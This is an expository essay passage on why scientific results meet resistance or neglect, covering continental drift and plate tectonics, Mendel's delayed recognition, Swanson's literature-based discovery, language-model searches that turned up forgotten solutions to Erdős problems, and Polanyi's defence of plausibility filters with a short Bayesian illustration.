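Critics also found an inconsistency in the theory. Wegener pictured continents ploughing through the ocean floor, with the Andes and the Rockies crumpling up at the front edge. If the floor was weak enough for a continent to push through, it was too weak to crumple the continent. Wegener knew he had not solved the problem, and wrote in the last edition of his book that the Newton of drift theory had not yet appeared.

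Others offered better mechanisms while Wegener was still alive. Reginald Daly, a Harvard professor and the strongest American defender of drift, suggested that the layer under the crust was glassy and could flow under long pressure. Sediment piling up at the edge of a continent would unbalance it until it broke and a piece slid downhill over the glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat built up until the layer beneath the continents began to melt, and that during those periods even very small forces, including the flight from the poles, could move a continent.

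The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern view. He proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer between crust and core. Hot material rises under the mid-ocean ridges, where continents split, and sinks at the deep trenches. In between, it carries the continents along like a conveyor belt, so they don't have to plough through anything.

Holmes and Joly both had to answer the strong objection that earthquake waves travel through the mantle as they would through a rigid solid. Joly answered that the mantle is solid now but may not always have been. Holmes, developing a point of Wegener's, answered that a material can be rigid under a quick blow and still flow under a slow push. Pitch, for example, shatters under a hammer but spreads out if left for years. There was evidence that the Earth behaves the same way, because Scandinavia has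 been rising since its ice sheet melted as material flows in underneath. Whether material would flow sideways under a continent was harder to establish, and nobody could yet measure mantle currents.

### Rejection in the United States

Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* gives the standard textbook explanation that geologists dismissed drift because it had no credible mechanism. Oreskes thinks this is false, because geologists all over the world debated mechanisms and many who read Holmes thought he had found the cause. She also points out that a missing mechanism cannot explain why Americans were so much more hostile than Europeans, who knew the same physics.

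Wegener's theory of continental drift clearly met with hostility. Rollin Chamberlin, a Chicago geologist, repeated a remark he had heard at a meeting, that anyone who believed Wegener would have to forget the last seventy years of geology and start again. Historians usually treat a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists in New York as the turning point. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, arguing that Americans had discussed drift extensively before then and that the symposium papers against Wegener did not justify rejecting every theory of moving continents.

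In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes explains the American reaction to drift through the standards of practice in American geology. Two of the three parts of her account concern method.

American geologists thought that good science began with observations and weighed several explanations against each other. Thomas Chamberlin, Rollin's father, had named this the method of multiple working hypotheses. They associated it with democracy because it was modest, pluralistic and suspicious of authority. Wegener seemed to start with a theory and then look for evidence, and his theory explained a great deal at once. American geologists considered this autocratic. Forty years later, many people thought it a virtue of plate tectonics that it explained so much.

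American geologists also relied on uniformitarianism, the principle of interpreting the past by processes seen at work today. Historical geologists inferred ancient climates from fossil animals by assuming that animals lived in the same sorts of places then as now. If continents had moved and rearranged the oceans and weather, a tropical latitude might not have had tropical animals, and the present would be a poor guide to the past. Americans thought this threatened the method that made the study of the past a science.

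The third part, on isostasy, is the most persuasive because it involves a specific technical commitment. Of the two accounts of how mountains balance, John Henry Pratt's held that mountains stand high because they consist of lighter rock, with every column of crust ending at the same depth. George Airy's held that the rock is much the same everywhere and that mountains have deep roots, as a tall iceberg does. The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie adopted Pratt's account for their calculations, assumed a uniform depth of compensation, and predicted gravity across the United States very accurately. Colleagues first took this as proof of isostasy in general and later as proof of Pratt's account in particular. But drifting continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places than others, which fits Airy's account and not Pratt's, and Americans kept Pratt's account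 when faced with this conflict.

This is close to Barber's first source of resistance, an established theory, except that the theory had gained acceptance by working well in practice. The geodesists had no obvious personal stake in it beyond having used it successfully.

Geologists who rejected drift still had to explain the matching fossils on separate continents. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had from time to time joined the continents and then subsided. Nobody had any evidence for these strips apart from the fossils they were meant to explain. Many American geologists accepted the idea anyway, and this greatly weakened Wegener's case. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough survey of the evidence for drift in 1937, but it had little effect in North America.

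The isthmuses are hard to reconcile with the standards that Oreskes describes. American geologists demanded modest theories resting on observation, yet they accepted an invented set of land bridges, which suggests that they applied their standards more strictly to Wegener than to Schuchert and Willis. Barber would have expected this, and it is clearer evidence of resistance than the harsh language.

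Wegener's standing probably mattered less. He was a meteorologist and a foreigner, and some critics stressed that he was an outsider. But Daly was a well-known geologist, and few of his colleagues took up the question when he urged them to.

Oreskes's explanation accounts better for the vehemence of Americans than for the delay. Europeans were more sympathetic, but most of them did not adopt drift either. Fano and Macchia write in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that little more than half a century earlier, drift was barely a working hypothesis, which only a few scientists thought worth attention. American method cannot explain why Jeffreys, in Cambridge, did not accept drift. Milsom objects on his own website that Oreskes has no feel for how geologists thought in the 1950s and 1960s. Most of them worked on continents, where the rocks are far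 more complicated than on the sea floor, and marine geologists were very rare. He adds that some of the fiercest opposition to plate tectonics came from Russia, where the powerful Vladimir Beloussov tolerated no dissent. That sounds more like authority, which Barber also counted as a source of resistance, than a concern for multiple hypotheses.

### What changed geologists' minds

The new evidence came from a field that had taken little part in the original argument. In the 1950s two British groups, one under Patrick Blackett at Imperial College and the other under Keith Runcorn at Cambridge and later Newcastle, were measuring the magnetism of old rocks. When lava cools, its iron minerals become magnetised along the Earth's field. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, so the angle at which it dips in a rock records the latitude where the rock formed. If the dip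 is *I* and the latitude is *λ*, then

tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*

A lava whose magnetization dips at 49 degrees therefore formed about 30 degrees from the equator. If it now lies 10 degrees from the equator, the land, the pole or both have moved since it formed.

At first geophysicists preferred to think that the poles had moved and the continents had not. To test this, researchers could use the magnetism of old rocks on each continent to plot where the pole would have been at successive dates. If only the poles had moved, every continent would give the same path. The paths differed, and those for Europe and North America came much closer together when the continents were repositioned to close the Atlantic. By the late 1950s results from India and Australia also pointed to moving continents. Many geologists were still unconvinced because they doubted that old rocks kept their magnetism reliably.

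Oreskes credits these results with inspiring the American geologist Harry Hess to revive Holmes's idea of mantle currents. Hess proposed in 1962 that new ocean floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, moves outward and sinks back into the mantle at the trenches. This fitted the thin layer of sediment on the sea floor, which should have been much thicker if the oceans were as old as the continents. Hess wrongly thought the ocean crust was mantle rock altered by water. His colleague Robert Dietz, who called the process sea-floor spreading, correctly proposed that the crust comes from eruptions of basalt.

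Marie Tharp's earlier evidence had met something like the reception Barber described. In the early 1950s Tharp, a cartographer, noticed a valley along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, as would be expected if the sea floor were pulling apart there. Her colleague Bruce Heezen, by her own account, dismissed the idea as "girl talk", and he took some time to accept it. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* quotes Oreskes naming Tharp among more than two dozen scientists who did the key work on plate tectonics.

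The decisive test combined sea-floor spreading with the discovery that the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. In September 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, reasoned that each strip of new basalt should record the direction of the field when it cooled. As the floor moves apart, the strips should form parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, mirrored on either side of the ridge.

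The idea also gives the speed at which the seafloor moves. If a magnetic reversal that happened 700,000 years ago shows up 14 kilometres from the ridge, the seafloor on that side has moved 2 centimetres a year, and the ocean is widening at twice that rate.

Many geophysicists were unconvinced in 1963, with some reason. The dates of the reversals were uncertain, and the available surveys did not show the symmetry clearly. Researchers dating lavas on land later identified a short period of normal magnetism about 900,000 years ago that had been missing from their timetable. The research ship *Eltanin* then recorded a magnetic profile across a ridge in the South Pacific. The profile's two sides were nearly mirror images and matched the corrected timetable. The United States Office of Naval Research had been paying for sea-floor surveys since the Second World War, for military reasons, so researchers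 already had large amounts of magnetic data to check. By 1966 they had confirmed the hypothesis.

Other results arrived at about the same time. In 1965 a Cambridge team used a computer to fit the continents on either side of the Atlantic together at a depth of about 900 metres, and found gaps and overlaps of around a degree on average. This answered critics who had called Wegener's fit a matter of wishful drawing. Earthquakes on the fractures that offset the ridges turned out to slip in the direction that spreading required, the opposite of what a simple offset would give. In 1967 and 1968 Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, showed separately that the movements of the crust could be described as rigid pieces rotating on a sphere. This was plate tectonics, and by the early 1970s it was the unifying theory of the earth sciences. (Surveys of who changed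 their minds, and how old they were, bear on Planck's principle and belong with the evidence on it.)

Geologists eventually accepted plate tectonics, which differs from Wegener's theory. Wegener thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, whereas in plate tectonics the continents and ocean floor move together on the same plates. Fano and Macchia call the modern theory quite different from his. A geologist who rejected Wegener's mechanism in 1925 and accepted plate tectonics in 1968 was right about the mechanism both times, but wrong in 1925 about whether the continents had moved.

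### Morley's rejected paper

Lawrence Morley, a geophysicist at the Geological Survey of Canada, independently had the same idea about the magnetic stripes as Vine and Matthews, and sent a short paper to *Nature* early in 1963. The journal turned it down for lack of space. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* then rejected it too, passing on a referee's comment that such speculation was suitable for cocktail parties but not for serious publication. By then, *Nature* was publishing Vine and Matthews's paper.

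The referee's tone is a good example of resistance, because it implies that a serious scientist would not publish the idea. But an editor could have preferred Vine and Matthews's paper to Morley's without any prejudice against drift. Vine and Matthews had a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean and had used a computer to model its magnetism, while Morley was reinterpreting maps that other people had already published.

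Morley lost much of the credit because of the rejection, but it delayed geology very little. Vine and Matthews published the same hypothesis within months, and the evidence that settled it did not come until 1966. If Morley had been the only one to think of it, the delay could have been much longer. It is difficult to know how many other rejected ideas were never proposed by anyone else.

### Rejecting drift without a mechanism

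Geologists had accepted many ideas without knowing the mechanism, which weakens the defence that they were right to reject drift until somebody could say what moves the continents. They agreed that there had been ice ages long before they agreed on a cause. They accepted that huge sheets of rock in the Alps had slid many kilometres over other rocks, although the friction seemed far too great and a good explanation came only in 1959. American geologists believed that thick piles of sediment turned into mountain ranges, though their theory was vague about how. Even plate tectonics won acceptance while people were still arguing about the forces that drive the plates.

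These examples show that geologists did not normally reject a claim just because its mechanism was unknown. They do not quite answer Jeffreys, though, because he claimed to have shown that continents could not move through a mantle as strong as the Earth's, whereas nobody had shown that ice ages were impossible. An effect that competent physicists say cannot happen is harder to accept than one whose cause is unknown. The closest parallel is the sliding sheets in the Alps, whose movement also seemed mechanically impossible but which geologists accepted on the evidence of the rocks. However, they could walk along the base of those sheets and map it, while the equivalent evidence for drift lay under several kilometres of water.

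Jeffreys's argument also depended on the mantle being rigid over millions of years, which earthquake waves could not establish. Holmes had explained why by the early 1930s, and the rise of Scandinavia was evidence for his view. From then on, the physics was a reason to doubt drift but no longer proof that it was impossible. Holmes was cautious about his own work, warning in his 1944 textbook that ideas invented to fit the requirements had no scientific value until independent evidence supported them, and there was almost none for mantle currents.

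On the evidence available in 1935, a geologist could reasonably have declined to believe in drift, but treating the question as closed is much harder to defend. In 1923 Du Toit went to South America to compare its rocks with those he knew in South Africa. Other geologists could have made similar comparisons without believing Wegener or knowing what moves continents. Hardly anyone in the United States did, and the matter rested there for two decades.

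## Results that go unread and the case of Mendel

The geologists who rejected continental drift knew about it, but a result can also be neglected because few scientists have read it. Scientists read a tiny share of what their colleagues publish, mostly in their own specialty and in languages they know. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery*, list an obscure author, an obscure place of publication and the barriers that specialisation creates between disciplines among the causes of neglect. If obscurity is the main cause, a good index should be enough to end the delay.

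Gregor Mendel seems to be the perfect example of a scientist whose results went unread. He was a schoolteacher who never held a university post, and he published his main work in the proceedings of a young provincial society.

### What Mendel counted

In *Experiments in Plant Hybridization*, Mendel explains that he chose peas because the varieties breed true and the flowers pollinate themselves before they open, so stray pollen rarely gets in. He tested 34 varieties for two years, kept 22, and picked seven traits that came in two clearly different forms. To make a cross, he opened an unripe bud, removed the stamens, and dusted the flower with pollen from the other variety.

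When Mendel crossed plants that had round seeds with plants that had wrinkled seeds, all the resulting seeds were round. He called the form that showed in the hybrid dominant and the form that disappeared recessive. Then he let the hybrids fertilise themselves, and wrinkled seeds came back, often in the same pod as round ones.

Mendel's first ten hybrid plants bore 336 round seeds and 101 wrinkled ones, about 3.3 to 1. Single plants varied much more. One had 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled, and another had 14 round and 15 wrinkled. The ratio stabilized only as the numbers grew. Over 253 plants he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, or 2.96 to 1, and the average over all seven traits was 2.98 to 1.

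In modern terms, the explanation is that a hybrid carries one element for round seeds, *A*, and one for wrinkled seeds, *a*, and each pollen grain and egg cell is equally likely to receive either one. A seed is wrinkled only if it gets *a* from both the pollen and the egg, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. The other three quarters get at least one *A* and are round.

The explanation also predicts that of every three round seeds, which all look alike, one should have *A* from both pollen and egg and breed true, while two should be hybrids again. To test this, Mendel raised 565 plants from the round seeds. Of these, 193 bore only round seeds and 372 bore both round and wrinkled seeds, a ratio of 1.93 to 1, compared with the expected 2 to 1.

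### Who knew about the paper

Mendel was well known in his own town. Brannigan (1979), in *The Reification of Mendel*, cites a Brno daily that reported both of his 1865 lectures, singled out the numerical comparisons, and described an enthusiastic audience. According to *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, a newspaper item had already told garden owners in July 1861 that he was trying to improve vegetables and flowers. When he died in 1884, two obituarists called his hybrid experiments epoch-making.

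The Brno society also posted the proceedings containing Mendel's paper to 138 addresses abroad, including the Royal Society and the Linnean Society in London. Brannigan names eight authors who referred to Mendel before 1900, but three of them, including one who wrote an encyclopaedia article on hybrids, had only copied the reference from Wilhelm Focke's 1881 book on plant hybrids. Charles Darwin owned Focke's book from November 1880, less than 18 months before he died.

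Most of those who read Mendel took little from him. In 1869, Hermann Hoffmann summarized Mendel's conclusion as a tendency of hybrids to revert to the parent species. Focke mentioned only that Mendel "believed that he found constant numerical proportions" among the hybrids. The exception was I. Schmalhausen, a student in St Petersburg, who seems to have understood both the separation of the elements and the ratio that follows from it. He read the paper after finishing his own research and discussed it in an appendix to his 1874 master's thesis, where few people would look for it.

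The most important reader of Mendel's paper was Carl Nägeli in Munich, to whom Mendel had sent a copy. *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* describes him as the leading researcher on natural hybrids and the person best able to see the relevance of the pea results. Nägeli first replied in February 1867, and the two men worked together until 1873. Vyskot and Siroky report from Mendel's letters that Nägeli treated the conclusions about peas with "mistrustful caution". Brannigan points out that Nägeli thought parental traits blended in the offspring, so he probably considered the separation of elements either wrong or peculiar to peas. Nägeli first wrote to Darwin five weeks after his first letter to Mendel, and nothing in their surviving correspondence suggests that he ever mentioned the pea experiments.

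For a long time people also blamed Nägeli for diverting Mendel to hawkweeds, whose hybrids bred true and so seemed to contradict his results with peas. Neither man knew that many hawkweeds set seed without fertilisation. *Mendel and Darwin* rejects this charge, since Mendel's 1866 paper had already described hybrids that breed true and he expected to find them in hawkweeds. Ten of Mendel's letters to Nägeli survive, but only fragments of Nägeli's own, so his side remains partly guesswork.

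### The events of 1900

The three botanists of 1900 were Hugo de Vries in the Netherlands, Carl Correns in Germany and Erich von Tschermak in Austria. *Johann Gregor Mendel* follows the usual account that they worked independently, but the details complicate it. De Vries published first, in French, without mentioning Mendel. He had also written a longer German version, in which he said that Mendel's paper was so seldom cited that he had learned of it only after doing most of his experiments. Correns received the French article on 21 April and finished his own paper by the next evening, remarking in it that de Vries, "by a strange coincidence", used Mendel's words dominant and recessive. Tschermak hurried his results into print soon afterwards.

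Olby (1997), in *Mendel, Mendelism and Genetics*, concludes that neither de Vries nor Tschermak arrived at the theory without Mendel's help, and that Correns had read Mendel's paper in 1896 and perhaps forgotten it. The best evidence about de Vries is a count he published in 1899. His maize hybrids had given 3,167 yellow seeds and 1,092 white ones, a ratio of 2.90 to 1, but he noted only that the hybrids could reproduce the types of both parents. He recognized the ratio in his own figures only after reading, or rereading, Mendel.

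How Mendel's paper reached de Vries is uncertain. He may have found it in a bibliography that the American botanist L. H. Bailey sent him in 1892. Bailey had taken the reference from Focke without reading the original. De Vries may instead have received a reprint in 1900 from a friend, the microbiologist Martinus Beijerinck. In either case, the paper had become hard to find by the 1890s, and it influenced de Vries very soon after he paid attention to it.

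### Would a citation index have saved Mendel?

In January 1970 Eugene Garfield published a two-page note in his magazine *Current Contents*, asking in its title whether scientists would have ignored Mendel's work if the Science Citation Index had existed a hundred years earlier. A paper's reference list leads readers to older works, while a citation index lets them look up an old work and find the newer ones that refer to it. Mendel began his paper by naming the best-known earlier experimenters on plant hybrids, such as Carl von Gärtner. With an index, any botanist who looked up Gärtner's book after 1866 could have found Mendel's paper in a few minutes.

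Better search would very likely have helped in the 1890s. In July 1899 the English biologist William Bateson argued that researchers should cross closely related varieties, sort the offspring one trait at a time and examine the numbers statistically. He did not know that Mendel had already done this. When he heard of Mendel's paper the following year, he looked it up at once and soon had it translated into English. With better search, he might have found it several years earlier.

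An index probably would not have changed much in the 1870s. Hoffmann, Focke and Nägeli all learned of Mendel's paper without one. Anyone who used an index to find it in the Brno proceedings would have read it with the same expectations as they did.

An index also covers only what its compilers include, and they might have left out a new journal from Moravia. Garfield had a similar problem. Mir and Ausloos describe how *Current Contents*, which had no peer review, fell largely outside the main citation databases, one of which credited the citations of 52 of its articles to a single editorial about a new building. Although Garfield was the most famous person in the field and owned the index, the 1980 *Current Contents* essay in which he introduced the term "delayed recognition" had only ten citations from other people by 2004.

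### Mendel among the hybridists

Many historians now doubt that Mendel's early readers missed his point. Mendel wanted a general law for the formation and development of hybrids. The word "heredity" does not appear in his title, and the botanists he discusses wanted to know whether crossing could produce new species. Olby traces this question to the Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus, who set it for his students in the 1750s. Academies in Holland, France and Prussia later offered prizes for experiments on it. Mendel wrote that hybrids which breed true "attain the status of new species", and he ended the paper by using his theory to explain how Gärtner had turned one species into another through repeated crossing. English-speaking students could easily miss this, because the most popular reprint left out the final section (Müller-Wille 2018, *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*).

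Olby also doubts that Mendel had the idea of a gene. Mendel wrote the offspring of a hybrid as *A* + 2*Aa* + *a*, whereas a geneticist writes *AA* + 2*Aa* + *aa*, with two copies of the gene in every plant. Mendel thought that only unlike elements separate when germ cells form. If like elements stayed together, their number would grow with every generation, so he cannot have pictured a fixed pair in each cell.

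Brannigan argues that a priority dispute in 1900 turned Mendel from a hybridist into the founder of genetics. De Vries had beaten Correns to the result. By calling it "Mendel's law", Correns implied that de Vries had not been first either, since Mendel, who had died sixteen years earlier, had found it before them both. Bateson then used Mendel's work against the biometricians, who measured small differences between individuals and thought that evolution worked on them. Bateson favoured the view that evolution proceeds by jumps, and Mendel's peas, which were either round or wrinkled, fitted that view. De Vries thought Mendel was getting too much attention. In October 1901 he begged Bateson not to "stop at Mendel", and he later refused to sign a petition for a Mendel memorial.

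Brannigan's argument is convincing about why Mendel got the credit, but much less convincing about why his results had gone unused. Brannigan concedes that the ratios and Mendel's explanation of them were new, though others had come close. In 1824 Alexander Seton reported in the *Transactions* of London's Horticultural Society that crosses of green and white peas gave seeds of one colour or the other and nothing in between. In 1868 Darwin reported that hybrid snapdragons had produced 88 plants with normal flowers and 37 with the unusual form, but he discussed the strength of the two tendencies rather than the ratio. A reader who grouped Mendel's paper with such familiar results would therefore have been right about its subject but missed what he had found. The statistician R. A. Fisher said in 1936 that each generation had perhaps found in the paper "only what it expected to find".

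Later research has made Mendel seem less isolated, though still unusual. Müller-Wille credits much of this research to Vítězslav Orel, who ran the Mendel museum in Brno. Mendel learned experimental method and probability from the physicist Christian Doppler in Vienna and cell theory from the botanist Franz Unger. In Brno he belonged to a society of sheep breeders who had argued about inheritance for decades. Each of these traditions had its own followers, but Müller-Wille thinks nobody else combined them. That would help explain why Mendel had an attentive audience but no reader interested in botany, breeding and arithmetic all at once.

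### Stent's reading of Mendel

Stent thought Mendel's results were neglected because nobody in the 1860s could connect discrete hereditary units to what was known of anatomy and physiology, and because Mendel's statistics were unfamiliar to biologists. He did not think the neglect was explained by Mendel working in a monastery or publishing in a provincial journal. By the end of the century microscopists had seen chromosomes and watched them divide, so Mendel's results made sense in terms of visible structures, and biologists had become used to statistics.

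This assumes that Mendel had proposed discrete hereditary units, which Olby disputes. The statistics are also a weak explanation, because Mendel's paper mostly reports simple proportions, and Francis Galton's statistical study of inherited talent came out only three years later. The lack of knowledge about chromosomes doesn't explain the neglect well either. Bateson did more than anyone to spread Mendel's ideas in Britain, yet he did not believe that the elements were material bodies, and he rejected the chromosome theory of heredity.

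A looser version of Stent's explanation fits the evidence better. During the 1880s August Weismann argued that the germ cells are independent of the rest of the body, and de Vries later proposed that heredity works through separate particles. By 1900 biologists were disputing whether variation comes in steps and had begun to treat inheritance as a subject of its own. Mendel's ratio was directly relevant to both. In 1866 it had answered a question about hybrids, and few people wanted a numerical answer to that question. Most of the 34-year delay therefore seems to have occurred because biologists had little use for the result, and obscurity probably accounts for the last few years.

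### Undiscovered public knowledge

Better evidence that obscurity can delay science comes from cases where the only obstacle was that nobody had read the work. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described one kind, which he called undiscovered public knowledge. Some specialists publish evidence that *A* affects *B*, and others publish evidence that *B* affects *C*. Nobody reads both sets of papers, so nobody notices that together they suggest *A* might affect *C*.

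Swanson's example began with Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold and the fingers turn white and numb. Doctors had no good explanation for it. Medical papers reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick, their platelets (the cells that form clots) stuck together too readily, and their vessels narrowed too much. Papers on nutrition reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky, and relaxes blood vessels. Swanson found that the two groups of papers almost never cited each other and that no article had combined their findings. He combined them and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

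In 1989, three doctors published a small controlled trial in which they gave 32 patients with Raynaud's symptoms either fish oil or olive oil and exposed them to cold. In the fish-oil group, the typical time before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to about 47. The prediction was partly right, since the treatment helped patients who had Raynaud's disease on its own but not those whose symptoms came from another illness.

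Zuckerman and Lederberg call a discovery postmature when scientists could have made it earlier with methods they already had, and would have understood it at the time. Swanson's discovery fits this definition because he made it by reading two sets of papers that doctors had no reason to read together, without any new theory or instrument.

There could be many others, because a library of a million papers contains almost 500 billion pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, and a chain from *A* to *B* to *C* often fails even when both links hold. The effect on *B* may be too small to matter, or *B* may be a symptom of the disease rather than a cause. Swanson later proposed a link between migraine and a lack of magnesium, and helped build software that listed the terms two sets of papers shared. People still had to judge which of those terms were meaningful.

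### Forgotten answers to Erdős's problems

Keyword searches miss relevant texts that use different words, and sometimes miss them because of spelling or scanning errors. Searches for Mendel's name missed the 1861 item about his garden in a digitised newspaper because the journalist had spelled it "Mendl" and the scanning software had turned this into "Wenol". Researchers found the item by searching for the German word for fertilisation. Large language models can match a question to a passage by its meaning, even across languages and notations, and in October 2025 they did this for problems on a list that mathematicians knew well.

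The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in his papers and talks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists them on a website and marks a problem "open" if he does not know of a solution. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, two mathematicians working with OpenAI, ran thousands of queries about the open problems through its model GPT-5. They found complete solutions to ten of them in published papers, and partial progress on eleven more. One of the ten had been solved about twenty years earlier.

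Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Many readers took this to mean the model had proved them. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The embarrassment somewhat obscured a real achievement, since GPT-5 had found papers unknown to Bloom, who follows these problems more closely than almost anyone.

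In January 2026, Feng, Trinh, Bingham and colleagues measured this more systematically in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran a Google model on 700 problems that Bloom's site still listed as open, and human experts checked its output. They resolved 13 of the problems. Eight already had answers in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed to be new. The team concluded that the 13 had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult. Eight in 700 is only about one per cent, but it probably underestimates the share of forgotten answers, because the October searches had already removed the easier finds and the model may have missed others.

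The team also found it difficult to establish that a solution was new. A model can learn an old proof during training and later reproduce it without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism." A search that finds nothing cannot rule this out, so someone who knows the field still has to check.

Erdős's problems are close to ideal for this kind of search. Each is a precise, written question, and mathematicians agree on what would count as an answer. Swanson had to guess which question to ask, and his answer was only a hypothesis until doctors tried it on patients. Before the 1890s hardly anyone was asking the question that Mendel's ratio answers, so few people would have searched for it even with a perfect search engine. Even for the ten problems of October 2025, the search only got existing solutions noticed. Mathematicians had managed for years without those solutions,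 which suggests that few needed one for their own work.

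## The argument that slow acceptance is worth its cost

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who later turned to philosophy, thought that some long waits for acceptance were a necessary drawback of a system that works. His own work had been through such a wait. Explaining a long wait by resistance or obscurity instead makes it look like a failure.

### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

Between 1914 and 1916 Polanyi published a theory of adsorption, the collection of gas molecules on the surfaces of solids. In this theory, the force on a gas molecule depends only on its position relative to the surface, and other gas molecules don't affect it. Stent reports that Polanyi had strong experimental evidence but that the leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous.

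Most chemists had a reason to reject Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solids. Physicists had just discovered the role of electrical forces in the structure of matter, so it seemed obvious that electrical attraction also held gases to solids. The molecules on a surface should then affect one another, but Polanyi's theory assumed that they did not. Most chemists preferred the account of the American Irving Langmuir, which Polanyi had not heard of when he worked out his own. After moving to Germany, Polanyi defended his theory before the experts there, including Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber. He later believed that continuing to defend it would have ended his career if he had not also published on more acceptable subjects.

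In the 1930s quantum mechanics gave physicists a new theory of the forces between molecules, under which gas molecules could behave as Polanyi's experiments had indicated. By then Polanyi's theory had such a bad reputation that chemists rediscovered it only in the 1950s.

Half a century later, Polanyi wrote that "this miscarriage of the scientific method could not have been avoided". He argued that scientists need a shared view of the nature of things to do research together, and so must presume that evidence against this view is wrong. He thought they had to disregard such evidence even when they could not explain it, in the hope that it would prove false or irrelevant.

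Polanyi's defence of slow acceptance justifies only part of the delay in accepting his own theory. Until about 1930 his critics had a serious physical objection. Once that objection was gone, they had no good reason to presume the theory wrong, yet it was neglected for about twenty more years. Nobody had the job of checking whether the reasons for rejecting a claim still held. Nor does the need for a shared view explain why defending the theory should have threatened his livelihood, since a field can ignore a claim without punishing the person who makes it.

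### Why scientists need a filter

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people working on a huge jigsaw puzzle. They go fastest if they work in sight of one another, so that everyone can see what each new piece makes possible. This only works if they can rely on the pieces already in place. Each scientist can judge only a tiny part of science, but that part includes the specialties next to their own, and these overlaps link the whole. Scientists accept most of science on the word of colleagues in neighbouring fields, who in turn rely on their own neighbours.

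Polanyi thought that "cranks, frauds and bunglers" would swamp the journals unless editors rejected papers whose conclusions looked unsound given current knowledge. He admitted that this would sometimes suppress original work of high merit, but thought the risk unavoidable. He also wrote that research stagnated where there was no strong scientific opinion, and that politics and business then decided who got posts and money.

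His example of a filter working well dates from 1947, when Lord Rayleigh (the son of the Lord Rayleigh in Barber's story) published simple experiments in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could pass on energies of up to a hundred electron volts. If true, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi later suggested another explanation and concluded that the physicists had missed nothing.

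Michael Polanyi did not want the demand for plausibility to admit only familiar ideas. He thought scientists should value a finding partly for how much it surprises them, because this encourages dissent, while the demand for plausibility encourages conformity. He gave no rule for how a field should balance the two, and no figures for how often the demand for plausibility keeps out true results.

### Memory transfer and extrasensory perception

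Stent, who quoted Polanyi with approval, applied the same reasoning to memory transfer and extrasensory perception. Around 1960 experimental psychologists began to report that an untrained animal could acquire what a trained one had learned if it was fed or injected with an extract of the trained animal's tissues. Biologists had recently learned that nucleic acids and proteins carry genetic information, and some people jumped to the conclusion that these molecules store memories too.

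Stent defended neurophysiologists for ignoring reports of memory transfer, though he acknowledged that the effect would have been extremely important if real. Nothing then known about the brain could explain how it would store a memory in a molecule or retrieve it. Other laboratories had persistent difficulty repeating the results, and research on memory transfer had largely died out by the end of the 1970s.

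In the summer of 1948 Stent heard Salvador Luria and R. E. Roberts, a scientist at the Carnegie Institution, argue about extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to learn things without the known senses. Roberts wanted to use beams of molecules to test whether a mind could disturb a random distribution. Luria said it was unworthy of a scientist even to discuss such rubbish. ESP contradicted elementary physics, he said, and supposedly only specially gifted people could produce it. Roberts replied that musical genius is rare too, and that scientists have a duty to test what they cannot explain.

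For years Stent thought both men were right. He changed his mind after reading a review by his Berkeley colleague C. West Churchman. Parapsychologists could fairly say that critics had examined their experiments more closely than any others in psychology, and that scientists had accepted many other effects on weaker statistics. Churchman answered that nobody had a hypothesis about how ESP might work, so nobody could tell whether a set of results came from ESP or from some other cause. Stent concluded that Roberts would have wasted his time even if his experiment had succeeded.

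Churchman's point works well against card-guessing experiments, where a hidden flaw could produce the same score as ESP and more trials would not remove the flaw. It works less well against memory transfer. If several laboratories had repeatedly obtained the effect with proper controls, neurophysiologists would have learned that their picture of the brain was badly wrong, even if they had nothing to replace it with. Avery's group worked for years on a transformation of bacteria that nobody could explain.

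### The arithmetic of unlikely claims

A field can be right to disbelieve a claim that comes with good evidence. If 1 in 100 claims that contradict accepted knowledge is true, and the evidence for one of them is ten times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, the claim still has only about a 9 percent chance of being true.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 claims are true and 990 are false. An experiment gives a positive result for 80 per cent of the true claims and, through error or luck, for 8 per cent of the false ones. That makes 8 positive results for true claims and about 79 for false ones, so a claim with a positive result has an 8 in 87 chance of being true, or about 9 per cent.

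The odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 99, and the evidence multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 99. A second result of the same strength multiplies them by ten again. The table gives the probability that a claim is true after one, two and three such results, for three starting points.

| Share of such claims that are true | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
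| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Each result has to be independent of the others. If two laboratories use the same contaminated sample, the second result adds almost nothing to the first.

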